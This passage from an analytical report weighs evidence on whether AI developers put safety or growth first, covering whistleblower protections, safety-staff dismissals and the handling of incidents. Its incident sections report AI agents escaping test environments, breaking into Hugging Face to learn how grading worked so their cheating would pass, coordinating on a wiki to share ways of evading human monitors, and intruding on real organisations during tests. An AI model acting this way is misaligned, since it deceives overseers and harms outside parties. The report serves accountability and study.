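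OpenAI published its policy for raising concerns later that year, and by mid-2025 no other large developer had published its own in full. Anthropic had a smaller version of the same problem. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements contained non-disparagement clauses, and promised not to enforce them against anyone with safety concerns. Both companies acted after public criticism, so their reforms are only modest evidence of their priorities. Meta, by contrast, used a severance agreement in 2025 to obtain an arbitrator's order that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy executive, from promoting her memoir criticizing the company, which Meta called false.

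A reporting channel is harder to judge from its description. The most important detail is who reads the reports. If a complaint about a rushed launch goes first to the executive who wants the launch, staff will soon stop raising such complaints.

### What the law protects

| Law | People it protects | Reports it covers | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the gravest safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law itself, reported to state or federal authorities or to suitable people inside the company | Contractors, most other staff, lesser harms, and disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators |
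| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Nobody specifically | None specifically | Staff must rely on the state's general labour law |
| The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act, reported internally or to authorities, and to the public in limited cases | Dangers that break no rule, and probably most staff outside the EU |

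Under Senate Bill 53, a single incident is a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Suppose an engineer working on a chatbot's payment system discovers that colleagues have skipped a test for biological weapons. The bill's special protection wouldn't cover her, because safety isn't her job. Older California law would protect her if she told the authorities about a suspected breach of the law, but not if she reported a danger that was legal.

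The bill gives fairly strong protection to the people it does cover. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief their directors every quarter. Those briefings would be excellent evidence for an assessor, but the bill doesn't require companies to publish them.

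New York's general labour law protects current staff, former employees and contractors who tell a supervisor or a public body about lawbreaking or about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A researcher worried about what next year's model might do could struggle to argue that the danger is specific.

None of these laws compensates staff if their report lowers the value of their shares. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) describes a bill before the New York City Council that would partly compensate them, by giving whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies part of any fines or penalties the city then recovers from those companies.

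### Surveys and counts of complaints

The number of objections a company receives is a poor guide to its culture. In the 1990s the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson compared nursing teams and found that the better ones reported more mistakes with drugs, not fewer as she had expected. She attributed this to nurses on well-led teams being less afraid to admit mistakes.

A similar effect could mislead someone assessing AI developers. Suppose two companies each have 100 safety staff. At the first, 10 people have a serious worry and 60% of them raise it, which produces six objections. At the second, 40 people have a serious worry but only 10% of them raise it, which produces four. The second company has four times as many worried people but fewer objections.

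An anonymous survey can separate the two companies if it asks people whether they have a serious concern and whether they have raised it. But results can also improve simply because worried people leave. If half of the 40 worried people at the second company resign, the proportion who are worried falls from 40% to 25% (20 of the remaining 80), though nothing else has changed. The people who stay also have shares at stake and may have grown used to practices that alarmed them at first. A company that wanted outsiders to trust its results would publish them with the number of safety staff who had left since the previous survey.

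Without such surveys, the *Pacing the Frontier* letter gives a small clue. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, yet nearly a quarter of the signatories on one copy of the list withheld their names. Some may have feared their managers, and others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers.

### Objections with a known outcome

Specific objections are much better evidence when outsiders can find out how managers replied. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), executives answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule.

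If this account is right, it is among the strongest evidence that OpenAI put speed first, because the warning was specific and early, and executives rejected it for a commercial reason. But the account is secondhand, from a letter by members of Congress that cites the New York Times. The original messages would settle what the executives said, and engineering records would show whether anyone improved the monitoring before July. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI hadn't mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from them in August.

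OpenAI has dismissed safety staff several times for reasons they disputed. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

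In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company accused her of sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". An employee who objects to a product may also have broken a rule.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

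The most recent case concerns three people. Tomek Korbak studied whether people can follow the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which is one of the main ways to catch a model misbehaving. He was also the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni tested models for misalignment, helped investigate the same incident and worked on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which the July open letter used.

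The case apparently began with an article in The Information on 1 September, which described how the design of Astra, a new OpenAI model, improved performance but made the model's reasoning less visible. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting, OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The team found disappearing messages to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI suspected the researchers of passing him details of its model designs and dismissed them on 1 October.

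Each of them described a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, without details and with nothing in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said that, in his exit call, OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the stated grounds a pretext.
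- Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, she had access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

On 8 October Korbak and colleagues published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied leaking to The Information and said the article had damaged their work on limits between companies. They said that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, and that Balesni had checked in with his managers throughout his outside work and understood that senior people supported it. They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models, and state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.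 They also warned that if conduct that was normal in September was grounds for dismissal in October, their former colleagues would have to guess what the rules were.

OpenAI answered that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company also gave NPR an internal memo from an unnamed research leader, who strongly agreed with the three recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

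The company's statements are not entirely consistent. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of violations to Fortune without linking the dismissals to METR. But the company told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the three employees' work with an outside evaluator, which implies that this work was part of the problem.

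OpenAI has not disclosed what information it believes they shared, who received it or which written rule forbade it. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked for those details and for a promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They gave the company until 13 November to answer.

A safety-led company might also have dismissed the researchers. It has to protect its model designs, and OpenAI had reason to be nervous because police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. The disappearing messages also weaken the researchers' case, though many people who work on security use them out of habit. As a rough estimate, a safety-led company might have a 10% chance of ending up in such a dispute, and a growth-led company 25%. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.4, which would lower a 50% estimate that OpenAI is safety-led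 to 29%.

Three kinds of record could change that ratio a lot. If the written policy in force in September clearly banned what the three did, the ratio would move towards 1. Any surviving messages would show whether Greenblatt received design secrets or only what the investigation needed. Personnel files would show how OpenAI punished engineers and sales staff for similar breaches. If those staff usually got a warning, it would be hard to believe that these dismissals had nothing to do with safety work.

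The earlier dismissals add to the evidence, but less than multiplying the ratios would imply, because reporters look harder for such stories at OpenAI than elsewhere, and the same strict security department could explain both the 2024 and the October 2026 cases. Applying a ratio of 0.4 for each of three episodes would reduce a 50% estimate to 6%, which is far too low.

Senate Bill 53 might not help the researchers even if their account is correct. It protects reports to the authorities and to suitable people inside the company, but OpenAI's complaint appears to be about conversations with outsiders. A developer that relies on outside evaluators could close this gap itself by stating in its contracts what staff may tell those evaluators.

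### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of caring more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. He wrote that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that some people in the industry believe AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade, and that his warning was not a marketing stunt. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

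Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. The company didn't immediately respond to reporters, though it had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Four days after the posts, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. The timing suggests Coxon may have influenced him, but Amodei gave other reasons, including the Hugging Face incident, which had also contributed to Coxon's decision to leave.

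Politicians responded quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October. Meta volunteered to appear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed later, and only after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. The council subpoenaed xAI after it didn't reply. Anthropic chose the head of its Frontier Red Team to represent it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta chose policy staff.

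Coxon's accusation is about Anthropic's priorities. He didn't report a hidden accident or accuse the company of punishing him, so his resignation is weak evidence about whether staff can object. The two colleagues who agreed with him are better evidence, because they criticised their employer where it could see, shortly before a share sale. If both still have their jobs and have received normal pay rises in a year, that will count in Anthropic's favour.

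It would also help to know whether Coxon raised his concerns internally before he left, what answer he got, and what he gave up by leaving two months before the listing. If he forfeited a large block of shares, his opinion is more likely to be sincere, though no more likely to be right.

### Departures and silence

A company with many public departures may treat its staff badly, or its staff may feel free to criticise it. Comparing its turnover with that of other companies can help show which explanation is more likely. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire found that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. OpenAI's overall turnover was therefore ordinary for a large technology company.

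Turnover among safety staff is more informative. Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to 16. That is a loss of nearly half, compared with about a third over two years for the whole company, though the periods may differ. He couldn't speak for everyone who left, but he suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and unready for it. He also told Fortune that staff who tried to publish research on the risks felt a chilling effect, and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what they could publish. An assessor could check this by comparing the papers researchers submitted for approval with those that were published.

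Many departures have nothing to do with safety. OpenAI lost its chief operating officer, its chief revenue officer and Altman's top deputy within about a month in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes these changes mainly to strategy, as the company tried to catch up with Anthropic in sales to businesses. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, lost several key employees to OpenAI in one week in January 2026. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) presents this as part of a fierce contest for talent.

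Where people go next is a clue to why they left. A safety researcher who moves to a rival for twice the pay gives outsiders little reason to worry. One who takes a pay cut to work for a charity, or leaves the industry as Coxon did, probably had a stronger reason to go. Several such people leaving one team within a few months would be more worrying, particularly if they hadn't planned it together.

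Ordinary technology firms have had similar disputes. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, left after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove her name from it. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential documents outside the company. Mitchell had been searching her emails for evidence of how managers had treated Gebru. As at OpenAI, the dismissed employee had been a critic and was accused of mishandling information. OpenAI's conduct therefore looks much like that of a large technology company, even though OpenAI claims to be different.

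Retaliation may also be common in other industries. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's 2020 survey of American workers, 79% of those who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation for it. That figure is based on workers' own judgement and includes slights as well as dismissals. Even so, it suggests that preventing retaliation would be an achievement, and that a company could reasonably publish evidence that it had done so.

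A lack of public complaints is hard to interpret. Google DeepMind has had fewer public disputes over safety than OpenAI, but its staff may be more content, more cautious or better at settling arguments privately. Alex Turner, a former researcher there, confirmed that he planned to attend the New York hearing, so at least one person felt able to speak after leaving. xAI's safety team was so small in early 2026 that it would probably have raised few objections even if everyone on it were alarmed. Staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have made almost no public complaints about safety, but they would have little to gain and a lot to lose by complaining, so their silence should barely change an assessor's estimate.

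## Examining how companies handle incidents and outside criticism

If staff stay silent, outsiders may not learn how a company treats risk until something goes wrong. An incident leaves evidence of who noticed it, whom they told, what the company changed and when each of these happened. High-hazard operators have decades of experience interpreting such evidence, much of it gained after disasters.

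### What accident inquiries look for

A good inquiry begins by assuming, as Kroll and colleagues advise, that the people involved were trying to avoid failure and made the best judgements they could with the information they had. Blaming and punishing one operator leaves the next one in the same conditions and teaches everyone else to keep quiet about mistakes. American aviation therefore separates reporting from punishment. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and has no power over their licences.

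Many of these reports concern near misses, such as an aircraft that lined up with the wrong runway and climbed away in time. Near misses are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes, so an organisation can learn from them before anyone dies.

A company's response to an incident has to correct the cause, not just the symptom. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several hospital patients massive overdoses. After one overdose, the manufacturer suspected a faulty switch, redesigned it and told hospitals that the machine was now far safer. Software faults later caused overdoses that killed other patients.

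### Challenger and Texas City

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on a freezing morning in January 1986. A rubber seal in one of the booster rockets failed, and all seven crew died. Vaughan traced the problem to the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, when hot gas damaged a seal that the designers had expected to stay intact. Engineers analysed the damage and judged the safety margin sufficient, and the flights continued. Each safe return made a damaged seal seem more normal. The night before the 1986 launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and the engineers' managers withdrew it.

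Vaughan called this normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from a safety rule because nothing has yet gone wrong. She found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, so investigators looking for a rule-breaker would have missed the cause.

Before the Challenger disaster, 24 shuttle flights had returned safely. If the risk on each flight was 1 in 25, the chance of 24 safe flights was 0.96²⁴, or 38%. If the risk was 1 in 100, the chance was 79%. The safe flights were therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk, which made them weak evidence for it, although they must have seemed like much stronger evidence to the people flying the shuttle.

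A company can also have a good record on one kind of safety while neglecting another. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. A panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, examined BP's five American refineries and reported in January 2007. It distinguished personal safety (preventing accidents such as falls) from process safety (preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks). BP's injury rates had been improving, and its managers had taken this as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. But measures that prevent falls do not stop a tower from overflowing with petrol. The panel also found that BP had often failed to identify the underlying causes of incidents or to finish correcting known faults. It recommended that an independent monitor report to BP's board for at least five years.

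At an AI developer, the nearest equivalent of an injury rate is how often a chatbot insults someone or answers a harmful question. These faults are common and easy to count, and customers complain about them. A developer could halve them without learning whether its test environment would contain a capable AI agent. Anthropic later found that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. It could have accurately reported that 99.996% of the runs caused no such intrusion, but that figure would not measure how serious the intrusions were.

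### OpenAI and Hugging Face

An assessor can follow any incident through seven stages: detection, internal escalation, notice to the people affected, public disclosure, outside inquiry, changes, and checks that the changes worked. The table shows these stages for three cases from the summer of 2026.

| Stage | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents | UK AI Security Institute test |
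|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Early signs in late May, the full problem on 19 and 20 July | A review in late July found incidents dating back to April | Activity ran from 25 to 28 July |
| Escalation | Testing continued after an alert on 27 June | Anthropic searched its past test runs | Staff contained it within about an hour of discovery |
| Notice | Hugging Face by 21 July, others over the following months | Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything | One targeted developer had already rejected the malicious code |
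| Disclosure | 21 July | 30 July | 4 August |
| Outside inquiry | Six days on site, covering one week of activity | Eight weeks, with an option to extend | Anthropic also studied the transcripts |
| Changes | Stricter monitoring and rules for stopping tests | Tighter security and a temporary halt to training | Live monitoring and finer network controls |
| Checks | Outside test of the monitoring | Little public evidence yet | Replays of the scenario |

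In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. Hundreds of its AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in which the company openly admits several failures.

The first signs came almost two months before OpenAI recognised the problem. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the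 service, and testing resumed. The leaders of that response didn't know about the message board, and by 8 July the agents had made another one.

The team had treated a symptom. Unlike the Therac-25's manufacturer, OpenAI already had information that would have pointed to the cause, but this observation from May hadn't reached the people who needed it.

There are also hints of normalisation of deviance. In a letter to OpenAI, Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, quotes an employee who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". State attorneys general (2026) cited press reports that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several fast tests at once, and that someone had disconnected the monitoring in some earlier tests. These accounts are anonymous and were passed on by officials who were already critical of the company. Notes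 from the 27 June decision would be better evidence. If the staff on call recorded that agents did this sort of thing all the time, the case would closely resemble NASA's acceptance of damaged seals.

OpenAI moved quickly once it understood what had happened. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 19 July, staff linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company went public on 21 July. But Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July and was investigating it, so OpenAI had reason to expect that someone would trace it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

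### The incidents OpenAI didn't announce

OpenAI was much slower to disclose an earlier episode. For about two months its agents had used DseWiki, a mostly dormant German website about programming, to share tips on cheating in tests and avoiding human monitors. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site, and the researchers inferred that employees had found out and intervened. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

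According to Satter and Seetharaman, OpenAI sent the wiki's host an unsigned email a few hours after Reuters took its findings to the company. Within days, researchers had found agents' messages on at least a dozen more websites. NPR reported later in September that the agents had also probed federal government sites without OpenAI's knowledge, and that the company was reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying affected organisations.

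OpenAI says in its defence that it treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and the wiki as misalignment, meaning a model not doing what its developer intended. It adds that the industry has no standard for reporting misalignment. The distinction has some basis, since Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) describes the activity on the other websites as falling short of hacking. But an airline would call the wiki a near miss. If the researchers are right that OpenAI knew about the wiki by June, it had a warning about agents coordinating outside their tests several weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face.

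As a rough estimate, a safety-led company might have a 20% chance of keeping quiet about such an episode and a growth-led company 50%, a likelihood ratio of 0.4. The episode was embarrassing, no American law required disclosure, and OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story. But the European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI sent it a report about the wiki, though the Commission hasn't said when. If the report arrived before Reuters called, the ratio would move towards 1.

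### How independent the inquiries were

OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they spent six days on site, took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts. They reported that OpenAI had made no undisclosed redactions that mattered to their conclusions.

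The investigators found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked, so that their cheating would pass. The agents could already produce the test's answers by cheating. This finding corrected news reports, which had generally described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. OpenAI might have reached the investigators' conclusion on its own, but outsiders would have had less reason to believe it.

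The inquiry covered 7 to 13 July, seven of the 69 days from the agents' first message on 12 May to the alert on 19 July. Greenblatt (2026) explains that the agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned remedies. The investigators therefore couldn't ask why staff had let the test continue on 27 June, though an air crash inquiry would probably have started with that question. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Fortune that groups such as METR depend on developers' goodwill for future access and must weigh how hard they can press.

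Anthropic's agreement with METR is considerably better. According to Anthropic, it runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. The last term matters because OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom said the company's complaint was about how he had talked to METR.

In September, Altman promised to give outside evaluators wider access. That would fix much of what was wrong with the July inquiry if the evaluators can choose the dates and the questions. In *The people building the most powerful AI*, Carson (2026) calls the promise meaningful progress but asks whether such oversight should depend on voluntary commitments. Carson wants Congress to require companies to report incidents in internal testing and to preserve the logs.

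### Changes, and whether they worked

OpenAI's most interesting change is that, for the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They would now need a reason to continue a test like the one in June, when the staff on call apparently needed a reason to stop. The engineers who wanted to delay the Challenger launch were in a similar position to the staff in June, because their managers expected them to prove that launching was dangerous.

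The company also says it has clarified who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. It has begun rewarding models in training for stopping when a task is impossible. This addresses a cause of cheating, whereas its earlier practice of patching each cheat as it appeared mostly dealt with symptoms.

There is less evidence that the changes work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they reached Hugging Face, but the company improved that monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the test is easy to pass. In October METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, and OpenAI has since extended the monitoring.

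OpenAI also released its Astra model on 3 September, six weeks after the disclosure, although its own tests had found that Astra's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. Blumenthal asked why the company had released it. A safety-led company might answer that other safeguards made up for the lost information, but it would want to show this before the launch.

### Anthropic's incidents and the British test

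After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its past cybersecurity tests for incidents, and nine days later it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which described three cases of Claude models gaining access to real organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

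The search counts in Anthropic's favour. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. It also had a reason to, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A growth-led company might still have published, because employees knew about the search and a leak would have looked terrible compared with OpenAI's disclosure. Probabilities of 70% for a safety-led company and 35% for a growth-led one seem fair, a likelihood ratio of 2.

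However, Anthropic detected the incidents poorly. The earliest happened in April, and the evidence was in the company's own records for about three months. The misunderstanding with Irregular explains how the models reached the internet, but not why nobody read the transcripts until a competitor had an accident. At OpenAI, staff at least noticed something in May.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test complicates any argument that commercial pressure causes such incidents, because AISI is a government body that tests AI models and has no product to launch. It deliberately gave models internet access, with some safeguards turned off, for tests that ran from 25 to 28 July. AISI reported that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, which included submitting malicious code to a software project,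 and an OpenAI model took the other two. AISI found no resulting harm.

Those tests began four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The institute is a public body with every reason to be careful, yet it didn't act on another organisation's accident in time, so an incident alone is weak evidence of whether a company is led by growth. The response is more informative. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, published an account a week after the tests ended, and scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

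In August the institute wasn't sure whether the model had believed it was in a fictional exercise. It later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about safe testing in its first statement, but in its own assessment in October it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

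Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing. Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers aren't known to have disclosed anything similar. They may have had no incidents, or may not have searched for them as Anthropic did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers defying their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. Given that many cases, a developer that reports none should be able to say how thoroughly it searched.

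### Whether the bad news is accurate

A company can disclose a problem and still understate it. In August, Anthropic published a risk report that discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reviewed the report in November and concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. METR also published a separate assessment on 5 November, for which Anthropic had provided internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research.

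Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's summary. The redactions could reflect concern about safety or a commercial interest in protecting Anthropic's methods. OpenAI's inquiry was more open on redactions, but its scope was much narrower.

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. The company said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that METR's work influenced Anthropic, but the company had warned three days before the assessment that it might soon meet the threshold, so it might have reached the same conclusion anyway.

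The understatement in August has no obvious commercial motive. Faster progress alarms people who worry about safety, but investors in an AI company would probably welcome it. The underestimate may well have been honest, since there is no agreed way to measure this kind of acceleration. Drafts of the August report would help show whether it was, particularly if someone had removed a higher estimate. Whatever the reason, Anthropic gave METR the data it needed to contradict the company in public, within weeks of a share sale.

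OpenAI has been less forthcoming with Congress. After the Hugging Face incident, two House members asked whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, says it refused to answer. The other, Casar (2026), called its 31 August reply insufficient because it didn't include the logs he had requested. The wiki episode became public about a week later.

### How ordinary software companies disclose

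Software companies have leaked data and suffered break-ins for decades, and the law now sets deadlines for disclosing these incidents. In the European Union, a company usually has 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach of personal data. Listed companies in the United States have four business days to disclose a cyberattack once they decide it is material to investors. Some companies report late or not at all. In 2016, hackers stole data on about 57 million people from Uber, which paid them $100,000 and concealed the theft for a year.

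OpenAI disclosed the incident one day after it connected its agents to Hugging Face, sooner than either deadline required. Anthropic's nine-day review was also quick for a search of that size. The wiki episode didn't resemble a data breach, so no familiar rule applied, and OpenAI said nothing in public. This pattern of disclosing promptly only where custom and law call for it is close to the definition of a growth-led company.

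Incident-reporting laws leave a wide gap. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien argue in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that even the Hugging Face break-in probably falls below the reporting thresholds of the state AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The EU's AI Act gives providers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days for the gravest. But the EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki incident fits neither category.

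### What regulators may find out

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Its power over deceptive practices is useful to an assessor because investigators have to compare a company's public statements with its staff's internal messages from the same time. Those messages might establish who at OpenAI knew about the wiki and whether anyone ordered silence, and they might help explain Anthropic's August risk report.

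Much of this may never become public. The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, and many end in settlements in which the company admits nothing. If a settlement required regular outside audits, as some of the agency's privacy settlements have, it would still give assessors a later check on whether the company had made the promised changes, as BP's independent monitor did for readers of the Baker panel's report.

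The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, Bloomberg reported on 4 December. The Commission can demand documents and examine the models, and it already has OpenAI's report on the wiki, so it could determine whether the company met its deadline. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers internal testing. Fines may also be harder to impose because most of the known incidents happened before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

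Legal action can also harm safety by discouraging candid internal reports, which investigators need but which can become evidence against the company that wrote them. Alabama's attorney general has already subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have told it to preserve its records. An engineer who notices something odd in a test may now hesitate to write it down. Aviation reduced this problem by having NASA, rather than the regulator, collect pilots' reports, but AI developers have no equivalent body to report to.

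## Assessing what leaders reward and tolerate

Whether an engineer writes down something odd depends largely on what happened to the last person who did. According to Schein, staff learn most from six things about their leaders: what they regularly measure and ask about, how they react in a crisis, where they put resources, how they behave and coach others, whom they reward, and whom they hire, promote and dismiss. He ranks mission statements, organisation charts and official stories lower, and argues that in a young company they work only if they match what leaders do.

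### Why acts outweigh speeches

Leaders can praise both safety and speed in a speech, but their decisions about promotions and budgets show which they put first. Schein describes a power company, he calls it Alpha Power, where any worker could stop a job that looked unsafe and wait for an expert. The company rewarded workers and supervisors for doing this, but middle managers felt their own careers depended more on productivity. The supervisors knew this and expected the bosses who praised safety to reward them for output.

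Consistent attention from leaders matters more than intense attention. One company president wanted his senior managers to develop their subordinates, so he tied half of each manager's annual bonus to it and asked every quarter what they had done. Schein thinks the regular questions had more effect than the bonus. Staff also learn from what leaders ignore. At Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker, the design departments often overspent and hardly anyone at the top remarked on it, so staff correctly concluded that a good product mattered more than controlling costs.

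Schein's example from General Foods is the most worrying for AI developers. The company moved successful product managers to a better product after about eighteen months, before anyone could know whether their marketing plans had worked. In practice, it rewarded them for writing plans that senior managers liked. An AI developer also has to promote its safety staff long before anyone knows whether their work would prevent a disaster. If it promotes people whose reports reassure executives, its safety reports will become more reassuring.

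| What leaders do | Sign of a safety-led company | Sign of a growth-led company |
|---|---|---|
| Measure and ask | The chief executive asks about unfinished tests as often as about sales | User numbers every day, safety once a quarter |
| React in a crisis | They thank whoever raised the alarm | They look for whoever talked |
| Allocate resources | Safety teams keep their chips when demand jumps | Safety teams lend their chips to product teams |
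| Set an example | They follow the release rules themselves | They ask for exceptions |
| Reward | Someone earns a promotion for stopping a launch | Only launches lead to promotion |
| Hire, promote and dismiss | Internal critics reach senior posts | Internal critics leave or lose influence |

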